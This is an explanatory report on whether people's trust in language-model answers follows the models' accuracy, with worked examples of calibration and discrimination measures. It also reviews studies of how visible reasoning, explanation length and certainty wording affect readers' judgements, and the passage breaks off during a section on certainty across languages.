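# Human trust in language models: whether it follows their reliability, and how visible reasoning affects it

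## Trust, reliance and reliability

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in fluent prose whether or not the answers are right. People judge how far they can rely on those answers, often with no way to check them. Researchers study whether this trust follows the models' accuracy, and how it is affected when some form of reasoning appears next to the answer, as it now does in many products.

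A reader who studied some physics at school might ask a model to solve a problem from an engineering entrance exam. She knows the vocabulary and has seen most of the equations, but she can't solve the problem herself. The model gives her a number and a page of orderly working, in which it restates the problem, picks an equation, substitutes the values and checks the units. Every line seems sensible to her. She has to decide whether to accept the number, but she has no answer key and can't redo the working herself.

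Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, argue that the people to study are those who can follow an explanation but cannot verify it. Someone who can solve the problem may ignore the explanation, and someone who doesn't know the subject finds every explanation equally hard to follow.

### Four terms and three awkward cases

In this report, trust is an attitude, a person's sense that they can count on a model or on one of its answers. Researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is what a person does with an answer, such as accepting it, acting on it, checking it or rejecting it. Reliability is how often a model's answers are correct on a given kind of question. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's rating of how much a model or an answer deserves trust.

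Perceived trustworthiness and trust are closely related, and questionnaires often fail to distinguish them, but they can differ. A pharmacist may rate a model as highly trustworthy in general but be unwilling to count on it for a child's dose, because even a small error could harm the child.

People can rely on a model without trusting it. Suppose a junior lawyer thinks the model makes things up, but she has twenty minutes before a deadline, so she pastes its summary of a contract into her memo without reading the contract. A questionnaire could accurately record her as a sceptic even though a log of her actions accurately showed that she used the model heavily and accepted its answers unchecked.

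Suppose someone asks how fast a ball is moving when it lands after a 20-metre drop. The model answers 20 metres per second, but its working uses the false rule that landing speed in metres per second equals height in metres. The answer is correct because the rule happens to agree with the proper formula, v = √(2gh), at this height. Taking gravity as 10 m/s² and ignoring air resistance, the formula gives √400 = 20. At 45 metres the true speed is 30 metres per second, but the rule gives 45. The person who trusted the model and accepted its answer got the right speed this time, but the model is still very unreliable on falling objects, which can't be learned from a single correct answer.

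The hardest case to judge is a person who accepts every answer from a model that is right nine times in ten. Her confidence may be about right on average but too high for some kinds of question. Suppose she asks 100 questions, of which 80 are simple recall and 20 are long calculations, and the model gets 78 of the recall questions and 12 of the calculations right. The model is right on 90% of the questions overall but wrong on 40% of the calculations, and she accepts those answers as readily as the rest.

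Whether that matters depends on what errors cost. Say a correct answer is worth b to her, a wrong one that she accepts costs c, and rejecting an answer leaves her where she was. If the chance of a correct answer is p, accepting pays when

p · b > (1 − p) · c.

At p = 0.9, she should accept an answer if the harm from an error is less than nine times the benefit of a correct answer. For the calculations, p is 0.6 and the limit falls to 1.5 times. If an error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, accepting all 100 answers gives her a net benefit of 90 − 30 = 60 units, while accepting only the recall answers gives her 78 − 6 = 72. Accepting every answer is therefore better here than rejecting every answer, but distinguishing the two kinds of question is better still. For this reason, researchers assess calibration (whether confidence matches the share of correct answers)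 separately from discrimination (whether correct answers get more confidence than incorrect ones).

### Lee and See's account

The vocabulary of this field is older than language models. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control, where people had for years trusted automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

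Writers before Lee and See defined trust in incompatible ways. Some treated it as an expectation about what another party will do, some as a willingness to be vulnerable to that party, and some as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See resolved the conflict with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands to lose something.

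For the physics reader, the chain might start with her beliefs that models do well on exam problems and that the page in front of her looks careful. Together, these beliefs make her feel that she can count on the answer. She then intends to write it down, but may or may not do so.

Each link can fail. The step from beliefs to attitude is partly emotional, and some people are more inclined to trust than others, so two readers with the same information can feel differently about the same answer. An operator who trusts the machine but trusts her own ability more will do the job by hand. Workload also affects this choice. People who intend to use a system sometimes lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See refuse to call reliance a form of trust because the word would then cover all these other causes, and nobody could tell which of them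 had produced the behaviour.

Time pressure, one of these causes, probably has the opposite effect with language models. In Lee and See's example, switching the automation on takes time, so an operator in a hurry carries on by hand. With a chatbot, the answer is already on the screen and checking it takes time. Hurry therefore pushes people towards reliance, as it did the lawyer, and high acceptance rates among busy users are a poor measure of how much those users trust the model.

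The layers also matter for study design. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) apply Lee and See's chain to people reading a model's reasoning. They asked readers whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the final judgement, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. They treat the third answer as a measure of perceived trust and the first two as proxies for behaviour. Agreement is a rather loose proxy, since a reader who already held the same opinion will agree without relying on the model.

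Lee and See also name three kinds of information that trust rests on, and this part of their account is the most relevant to visible reasoning. Performance is what the automation does, including its track record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it for that. People use what they know about one to fill gaps in another, so an operator who understands the process can estimate the performance.

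The physics reader has almost no performance information. She does not know how often this model gets this kind of problem right, and she cannot tell whether the answer in front of her is correct. The page of working looks like process information, and she can use it to guess at the performance she cannot observe. This is reasonable if the page accurately describes how the model reached its answer. That property is called faithfulness, and it is separate from how well the page reads.

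The comparison with autopilots is less apt here, because an autopilot does not produce written arguments for its choices. Palod and colleagues draw a similar contrast with earlier work on explainable AI, which dealt with narrow systems that were good at one task but opaque to their users, so explanations were meant to raise trust. A language model can produce a palatable explanation for nearly anything, with no guarantee that its answer is correct, so raising trust is no longer obviously the right goal.

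### What readers see

A reader may see only a model's answer, or the answer with additional text. That text can have one of several origins, which are often hard to tell apart by reading it.

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. The model generates each piece of text from what precedes it, so the trace is part of the input for the answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes Claude models restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. This makes raw traces messy. In August 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher called them long and confusing, and thought this was probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

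A reasoning summary is a shortened account of the trace that the user sees instead of the trace itself. Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary than the one that did the reasoning.

A post-hoc explanation is a justification generated after the answer is fixed. To produce one, someone gives a model a question and an answer, which need not be correct, and asks it to argue for that answer.

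The tidy page in the opening example could be a summary, a post-hoc explanation, or a worked solution within the answer. A worked solution is a borderline case, because if the model had already reached its number in a hidden trace, the solution is closer to a justification than to a record. The page is unlikely to be a raw trace, since those are seldom that tidy.

By late 2026 the largest companies had mostly stopped showing raw traces. Anthropic's practice is the best documented. Users of the Claude app see a timer while the model works, then a "Thinking" section above the response that they can expand. According to Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, the section contains a summary of the thought process, which occasionally breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable because safety systems have flagged something in it. Another model writes the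 summary, but Anthropic still tells users that reading it "can be valuable for verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion".

Developers who build their own products on Claude see less of its reasoning by default. No setting returns the raw chain of thought, and newer models also omit the summary unless the developer requests it. A person using Claude through another company's app may well see only the answer. Anthropic took the opposite approach when it introduced extended thinking. It showed the raw thought process and listed trust as the first benefit, arguing that watching the model think makes its answers easier to understand and check.

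OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning. Its developer documentation states that reasoning tokens (the units of text in the trace) are not visible through its programming interface, though it bills for them. Developers can get summaries there only if they opt in, according to OpenAI documentation quoted by a forum member in *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*. The term "reasoning summary" also seems to cover different amounts of detail in different products. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread from the summer of 2026 on OpenAI's developer forum, a user sent the same coin-weighing puzzle to a model through Codex, the company's coding tool, and through the paid interface. Codex returned only headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the paid interface returned whole paragraphs. This is one user's test, and OpenAI may have changed the summaries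 since.

The evidence for ChatGPT and Google's models comes from Palod and colleagues, who describe OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as all showing users what appears to be a summary of the model's reasoning. ChatGPT also no longer always finishes reasoning before it starts to answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announce in the 7 October entry that GPT-6 can begin answering while it continues to think or use tools, and then add further findings. A reader may therefore have partly accepted an answer before the model has finished working on it. The same release lets ChatGPT mix text with diagrams and interactive elements such as calculators.

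Raw traces are now available mainly from models whose weights anyone can download. Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1 because it gives access to its trace. Developers can also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models will not offer this for the time being. Studies of how people respond to raw traces therefore examine something that most users of the big commercial products no longer see, and their results may not apply to summaries.

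### Who judges, and what hangs on it

Most of the people judging answers are users. They take the medicine, file the memo or run the code, and if they accept a wrong answer, they or people around them bear the consequences. They also get some feedback on whether the answer was right, at least when an error is visible, as when code crashes.

Companies also pay raters to read answers, often two to the same question, and mark which is better. Developers use these preferences to train models. A rater comparing two answers about a drug interaction is not going to take the drug. Lee and See hold that trust is involved only when a person depends on the agent for some goal of her own. By that standard, the rater makes a judgement of perceived trustworthiness but does not rely on the answers. She may well check them less carefully than a patient would. Like the physics reader, she may also be judging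 work that she could not have done.

A rater's errors also affect more people than a user's. A user who accepts a wrong answer because its reasoning looked careful ends up with one wrong answer, but if raters regularly prefer such answers, their preferences help train the next model to produce them for all its users.

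## Measuring whether trust follows reliability

When researchers write that trust tracks reliability, they may mean that its level matches the model's accuracy (calibration) or that it is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones (discrimination). A person can manage one without the other. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. Someone who knows only this figure and says she is 60% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her choose which answers to use. Someone else says 99% for every correct answer and 95% for every incorrect one. His confidence is far too high, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use it to separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

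Psychologists make the same distinction for people judging their own work. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) call the two abilities metacognitive accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity. Their participants solved problems with a model's help and rated their confidence in their own responses. That isn't quite the same as confidence in the model's answer, since a participant can confidently reject that answer.

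In an invented example to illustrate the measures, a rater reads 100 answers, 60 of them right, and states one of two levels of confidence in each.

| Her confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Her mean confidence is (70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.78, and the model's accuracy is 0.60, so on average she is overconfident by 18 percentage points. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. If a rater were 90% sure of 50 answers and 30% sure of the other 50, and 30 in each group were right, her mean confidence would equal the model's accuracy of 60%, even though she was overconfident by 30 points in the first group and underconfident by 30 points in the second.

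Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this. The researcher groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |confₖ − accₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, N is the total, and confₖ and accₖ are the group's mean confidence and share correct. In the 90% group, 45 of 70 answers are right, or 64.3%, so the gap is 0.257. The 50% group has no gap. The ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.257 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.18. This equals the difference between her average confidence and her overall share correct only because she is not underconfident in either group.

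ECE needs a fair number of answers in each confidence group. Fernandes and colleagues gave each participant ten problems, so a participant who stated ten different confidence levels would have only one answer in each group. Each group's accuracy would then be either 0 or 1, and even a well-calibrated person would get a large ECE. Researchers can widen the groups or pool the participants, but with pooling, one person's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence.

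The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence f in an answer and the outcome o, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Her 45 right answers at 90% add 0.01 each, her 25 wrong answers at 90% add 0.81 each, and her 30 answers at 50% add 0.25 each. The total is 0.45 + 20.25 + 7.5 = 28.2, which divided by 100 answers gives a score of 0.282. She would have scored better by saying 60% every time (0.24) or even 50% every time (0.25).

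The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and a little algebra separates them:

0.282 = 0.240 + 0.046 − 0.004

The first number, p(1 − p), depends only on the model's accuracy, p. The second is the penalty for poor calibration, which is the average squared gap between her confidence and the accuracy in each group. The third is her credit for discrimination, which is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall 60%. If she learned to say 64% where she now says 90%, the penalty would fall to zero and her score would fall to 0.236, barely better than the 0.24 of someone who always says 60%. Training her to be less confident would therefore fix most of what the Brier score penalises but barely improve her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

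### Area under the curve, d′ and c

One measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the chance that a rater was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of right answers she accepts against the share of wrong answers she accepts as she loosens her standard.

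Pairing each of her 60 right answers with each of her 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 15 = 675 of them, the wrong one does in 15 × 25 = 375, and the other 1,350 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (675 + 675) / 2,400 = 0.56, only slightly better than guessing.

A model's own confidence scores can also discriminate well or badly between its right and wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a person may make better decisions with a less accurate model if its confidence scores discriminate better.

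Often a study records only whether a person accepted an answer. Signal detection theory, which researchers have long used to study people monitoring machines, provides two measures for such data. Suppose the rater accepts the 70 answers she is 90% sure of and rejects the rest. Her hit rate H, the share of right answers she accepts, is 45/60 = 0.75. Her false-alarm rate F, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 25/40 = 0.625. Then

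d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.674 − 0.319 ≈ 0.36

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)] ≈ −0.50

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. The theory assumes that each answer makes a stronger or weaker impression on the rater, and that the strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the strength above which the rater accepts an answer, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. (It is unrelated to the cost c in the earlier inequality.) A negative c means she leans towards accepting. For comparison, a rater who accepted 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones would have a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

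Suppose the rater now sees an explanation with each answer and accepts 54 of the 60 right answers instead of 45, but also 33 of the 40 wrong ones instead of 25. Her d′ is 0.35, practically the same as before, while c has moved from −0.50 to −1.11. The explanations have made her more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Her overall accuracy barely reflects this change, rising from 60 correct judgements in 100 to 61.

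*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated paper with the same main title, found a shift in the other direction, though its judges were language models. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, with accounts of the checking that ranged from none to very detailed. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but the most affected model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96% as the accounts grew longer. An accuracy score alone would have shown that this model's judgments got worse, but not that it had become more inclined to reject recommendations. The models were always given the review that exposed each error, so the result can't be extended to errors that are hard to find. Chen and colleagues count rejection as the positive response, so a negative c in their paper means a leaning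 towards rejection.

Whether a c of −0.50 is a fault depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the rater gains 45 − 25 = 20 units from the 70 answers she accepts. Accepting all 100 would also gain her 20, so her leniency does no harm. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, her total is 45 − 75 = −30 units, and she would do better to accept nothing. But because she is 90% confident, she expects 63 of the 70 to be right and 7 to be wrong, for a gain of 63 − 21 = 42 units. A person with the same weak discrimination but better calibration would have known to accept nothing.

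Neither signal-detection measure gives a usable value when someone accepts all the right answers or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to the count and one to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. However, the correction can make d′ positive for someone with no discrimination. A rater who accepted all 100 answers in the invented case did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, but she gets a corrected d′ of 0.15 because there are more right answers than wrong ones. In small studies with unequal numbers of right and wrong answers, a d′ of that size may not reflect any real ability to tell them apart.

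### False trust depends on the model

Palod and colleagues, in their experiment on explanations, use a measure they call false trust. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The rater in the example accepts 70 answers, 25 of them wrong, so her false trust is 36%. The measure has an obvious appeal, since it is the risk a person runs each time she acts on an answer she has accepted. But it depends on the model as well as on her. In terms of the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the model's accuracy p,

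false trust = F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + Hp].

Someone who accepts every answer has H = F = 1, so the formula reduces to 1 − p, the model's error rate. Her false trust is 50% with a model that is right half the time and 10% with one that is right 90% of the time, even though she doesn't tell right answers from wrong ones with either model.

| False trust when the model is right in | 50% of answers | 60% | 90% |
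|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| The rater in the example (H = 0.75, F = 0.625) | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| A careful reader (H = 0.9, F = 0.2) | 18% | 13% | 2% |

The careful reader judges answers far better than the other two. But with a model that is right half the time, her false trust is 18%, higher than the 10% of someone who accepts everything from the better model. We therefore can't rank readers, or kinds of explanation, by comparing false trust across studies whose models differ in accuracy.

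Palod and colleagues chose problems on which the model was right exactly half the time. They note that when a model is nearly perfect, false trust is rare and every kind of explanation seems to work. Their comparison of explanations is fair within the study, but the percentages they report overstate the risk of false trust for anyone using a more accurate model.

A person can also lower her false trust by accepting very few answers. If 60 of 100 answers are right and she accepts only one of those, her false trust is zero, but she has rejected 59 right answers. Palod and colleagues therefore also report how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. These two rates do not depend directly on how often the model is right.

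### Agreement and reliance

Acceptance is still an imperfect sign of reliance, because a person may accept an answer either because the model persuaded her or because she had already reached the same answer. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, proposed measures that separate these two cases. The person answers alone, sees the model's answer, and then gives a final answer. The measures count only cases in which her first answer differed from the model's.

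Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often a person switches to the model's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the model's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the model's was wrong. Both are shares from 0 to 1, and a person who scores 1 on both accepts the model's correction every time they are wrong and never gives up a right answer for a wrong one.

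Suppose the 100 questions have yes-or-no answers, and two raters, Ann and Ben, each end up accepting 45 right answers and 25 wrong ones. They have the same d′ and the same false trust, even though their first answers differed.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed at first, model right | 20 | 30 |
| Switched to the model's answer | 5 | 15 |
| RAIR | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Disagreed at first, model wrong | 16 | 30 |
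| Kept their own answer | 15 | 15 |
| RSR | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Ann rarely changes her answer when she disagrees with the model. She accepts so many of its answers because she mostly thought the same thing to begin with, including in 24 of the 25 cases where both were wrong. Ben switches to the model's answer in half of their disagreements, whether or not he should. An older measure, the switch fraction, is the share of initial disagreements in which a person changes their mind. Campagner et al. (2026) give its formula alongside those for RAIR and RSR. It is 17% for Ann and 50% for Ben, which shows that Ben is more easily swayed but not whether switching helped him.

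Overreliance also has more than one definition. If it means accepting any wrong answer from the model, Ann overrelied 25 times. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where someone switches from the right answer to the model's wrong one, because if they agreed with the model from the start, we can't tell what they relied on. By that definition, Ann overrelied once.

Data from real decisions look more like Ann than Ben. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its advice 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person rejected its advice 80% of the time. These rates give a signal-detection d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people discriminated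 weakly and leaned towards keeping their own view. Most of this advice was a label or a probability rather than a long argument. These people had also already committed to an answer and so had a position to defend, unlike someone who asks a chatbot a question she can't answer.

High self-reliance is not always good, either. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People who always followed the AI would have been right in about 62% of these disagreements, while the actual participants, at the rates above, were right in about 52%. Always following the AI may be the best policy available to someone who can't tell good advice from bad, even though it produces an RSR of 0, which looks like blind trust.

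*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this problem by defining reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and by comparing the person's results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It divides the loss relative to that decision-maker into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and the other from failing to tell when to follow it. Ann might gain from following the model more often, whereas Ben's main problem is that he follows it in the wrong cases.

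RAIR and RSR also require people who can attempt the question. The physics reader has no first answer of her own, so neither measure applies to her, and hit and false-alarm rates are the better choice. The two measures also leave out cases where the person and the model give different wrong answers, which can happen when a question has more than two possible answers. Asking for a first answer may also change behaviour, since it makes people think before they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them participants decided in two or more steps, which ordinary chatbot users seldom do.

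### What questionnaires measure

Asking people how much they trust a model is much easier than observing what they do with its answers. Twenty of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed included self-reports, such as ratings of trust, confidence or mental effort. The reviewers conclude that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice. A person may report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with her. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw summaries of a model's reasoning reported more trust than those who saw only answers, but solved no more problems.

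*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, presents a careful trust questionnaire called the PT-LLM-8. It asks people about the language model they use most. The team started from TrustLLM, a framework for testing models on eight qualities, and wrote one item for each. People rate from 0 to 10 how far they trust the model to be accurate, protect their data, be fair, avoid harmful content, perform well across topics, explain how it generates its responses, use feedback to correct errors, and comply with the law. The item on legal compliance replaced machine ethics, which the team thought users could not reliably judge.

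The team recruited 966 people in Britain through the research platform Prolific in 2025 and kept 752 after dropping incomplete responses, failed attention checks and people who neither used a model often nor relied on one much. They ran a factor analysis on half the sample to see how many underlying attitudes the eight items reflected, and a single factor accounted for 64% of the variation. They used the other half to test whether a one-factor model fitted. Most indicators of fit were good, but one measure of misfit was 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.08. The team attributed this to a known bias in small models and ran simulations to support that explanation, but 0.09 was slightly above the range that held 95% of the simulated values.

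Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items correlate, was 0.90 out of 1, so the total score is consistent. But this may be because people gave the same general impression on all eight items. Ratings of accuracy and data security correlated at 0.66, although users can sometimes check a fact and can almost never see what happens to their data. The item on explanations has a similar weakness, because users can judge whether an explanation is clear but not whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

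To validate the scale, Yankouskaya and colleagues compared scores with participants' other self-reports. Personality and self-belief together explained about 10% of the variation in scores. Perceived helpfulness, competence with the model and frequency of use explained about 24%. The paper is inconsistent about self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can succeed at what she attempts. In the results section, it is the strongest positive predictor in the first comparison, but in the discussion the team try to explain why it had no association. They acknowledge the limits of self-report and recommend adding behavioural measures.

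The wording is also a problem, because Yankouskaya and colleagues want to measure perceived trustworthiness as distinct from trust, yet every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will". The pharmacist who thinks highly of a model but won't rely on it for a child's dose would have trouble deciding how to answer.

Researchers can use a scale of this kind to track attitudes over time or compare groups of users. It cannot show whether trust follows reliability, because nobody checked how accurate each respondent's usual model was on the questions she asks it, and a rating of 7 out of 10 is not an estimate that 70% of its answers are right. One rating per person also cannot measure discrimination between right and wrong answers. The invented rater and someone who spotted all 40 of the model's errors might both give it an 8 for accuracy. To tell them apart, a researcher needs their judgements of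 individual answers and a key showing which answers were right.

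## How far people misjudge the accuracy of model answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues collected people's judgements of individual answers and the model's confidence in each one. The model's confidence helps distinguish between two reasons people might misjudge answers. The model might have no usable information about where it is likely to be wrong, or it might have that information but leave it out of its explanations.

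### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and researchers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score, which ordinary users don't see. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to one. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

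OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects from high school to professional level. GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. For each model, the team chose about 350 questions spread over the range of the model's confidence, which made hard questions more common than in the full sets. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of these questions correctly, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o mini 63%.

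The readers were 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each judged 40 answers, reading the question and the model's explanation of its answer and then stating the probability that the answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 people read default explanations, which the models gave when simply asked to explain their answers. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the team had varied in length and degree of certainty. The models generated all the explanations after answering.

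The table gives expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) and area under the curve (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) for the first experiment.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE of readers' confidence | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| AUC of the model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers' confidence | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

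Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE the calibration gap and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. The calibration gap was large for the multiple-choice questions, where readers were mostly overconfident. It was nearly zero for the trivia questions, even though readers overrated GPT-4o mini's answers and the model's own confidence was somewhat too low. The trivia group differed from the others in both the model and the type of question, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the smaller gap.

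The discrimination gap was about the same for all three models. Given one right and one wrong answer, readers were more confident in the right one about 59 times in 100, while the model's own confidence favoured the right one 75 to 78 times. The models therefore contained useful information about their errors, but very little of it reached people through the explanations. The AUC formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties, whereas the usual method counts each tie as half. If the team used the printed formula, it understated how well people discriminate, since people tend to answer in round numbers, which produces many ties.

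The choice of questions also affects how overconfident readers seem. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, so readers of GPT-4o mini's answers were at most about 80% confident on average, while the model was right 63% of the time. On the 5,000 trivia questions from which the team drew its sample, the model was right 85% of the time, so readers with the same average confidence would have been slightly underconfident. PaLM 2 got 51% of the full test right and 50% of the sample, so a surplus of hard questions can't easily explain why readers overrated it.

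People who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging the accuracy of the answers. Steyvers and colleagues split readers of GPT-3.5's answers by whether they expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right themselves. Those who did had nearly the same calibration error as the rest (0.289 and 0.292), and the small difference in AUC (0.60 and 0.58) could easily be due to chance. Readers rated their own knowledge, so real experts might do better.

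All three models are now several generations old. Newer models are more accurate, which reduces overconfidence even if people learn nothing. Someone who is 80% confident in every answer is 30 points too confident in a model that is right half the time, but perfectly calibrated for one that is right 80% of the time. She would still be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To find out whether people have improved at this, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on questions that current models often get wrong.

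### Longer explanations and more certain wording

For the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, in responses of three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses, at about nine words, contained only the answer and the statement of certainty.

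Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the team's analysis favoured no real difference by about four to one. In signal detection terms, longer explanations made people more willing to accept answers but no more sensitive to errors. The physics reader who sees a full page of working may therefore be more confident than if she had seen only the number, even if the page doesn't help her judge whether the number is right.

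These AUCs are even lower than in the first experiment, probably because of the design. The team showed each question with all three degrees of certainty to different readers, regardless of the model's actual confidence. The wording was therefore uninformative, but most readers relied on it, which made their judgements worse.

Because readers responded so strongly to the wording, a model could convey some of the information that default explanations leave out by writing "I am not sure" when its internal confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with their existing ratings by keeping, for each question, only those from people who had happened to see wording that matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" explanations when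 it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" explanations when it was above 75%.

With matched wording, readers' AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and from 0.60 to 0.65 for PaLM 2. Their calibration error fell to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, 0.111 for GPT-4o mini and 0.225 for PaLM 2. The AUC gains closed more than half of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, about half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2.

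These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, however, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still an improvement (an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20). The simulation may also understate the gains in another way, because no participant dealt with a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so none could learn that "I am not sure" was informative.

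The prompts also changed the arguments in the explanations as well as the tone. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it generated an explanation that the velocities might differ, which ended by naming another option as the correct answer. A reader who then lost confidence was responding to the argument as well as the uncertain wording. In another experiment, with 81 people, the team had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite the same default explanation in more or less certain language, which changes the argument less. The results were similar, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, so the wording probably accounts for much of the effect.

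In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves. Matched wording improved their judgement of the model's accuracy but did not make their own choices more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to choose a better one.

### Certainty in other languages

Whether phrases such as "I am not sure" help people judge a model's accuracy depends on how people understand them, which varies between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. Models seldom express certainty or doubt unprompted, so the prompts included example answers that did. Paid annotators rated the certainty of GPT-4o's expressions as weak ("I think"), moderate or strong ("I am 100% sure"),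 and a classifier trained on their ratings rated Llama's.

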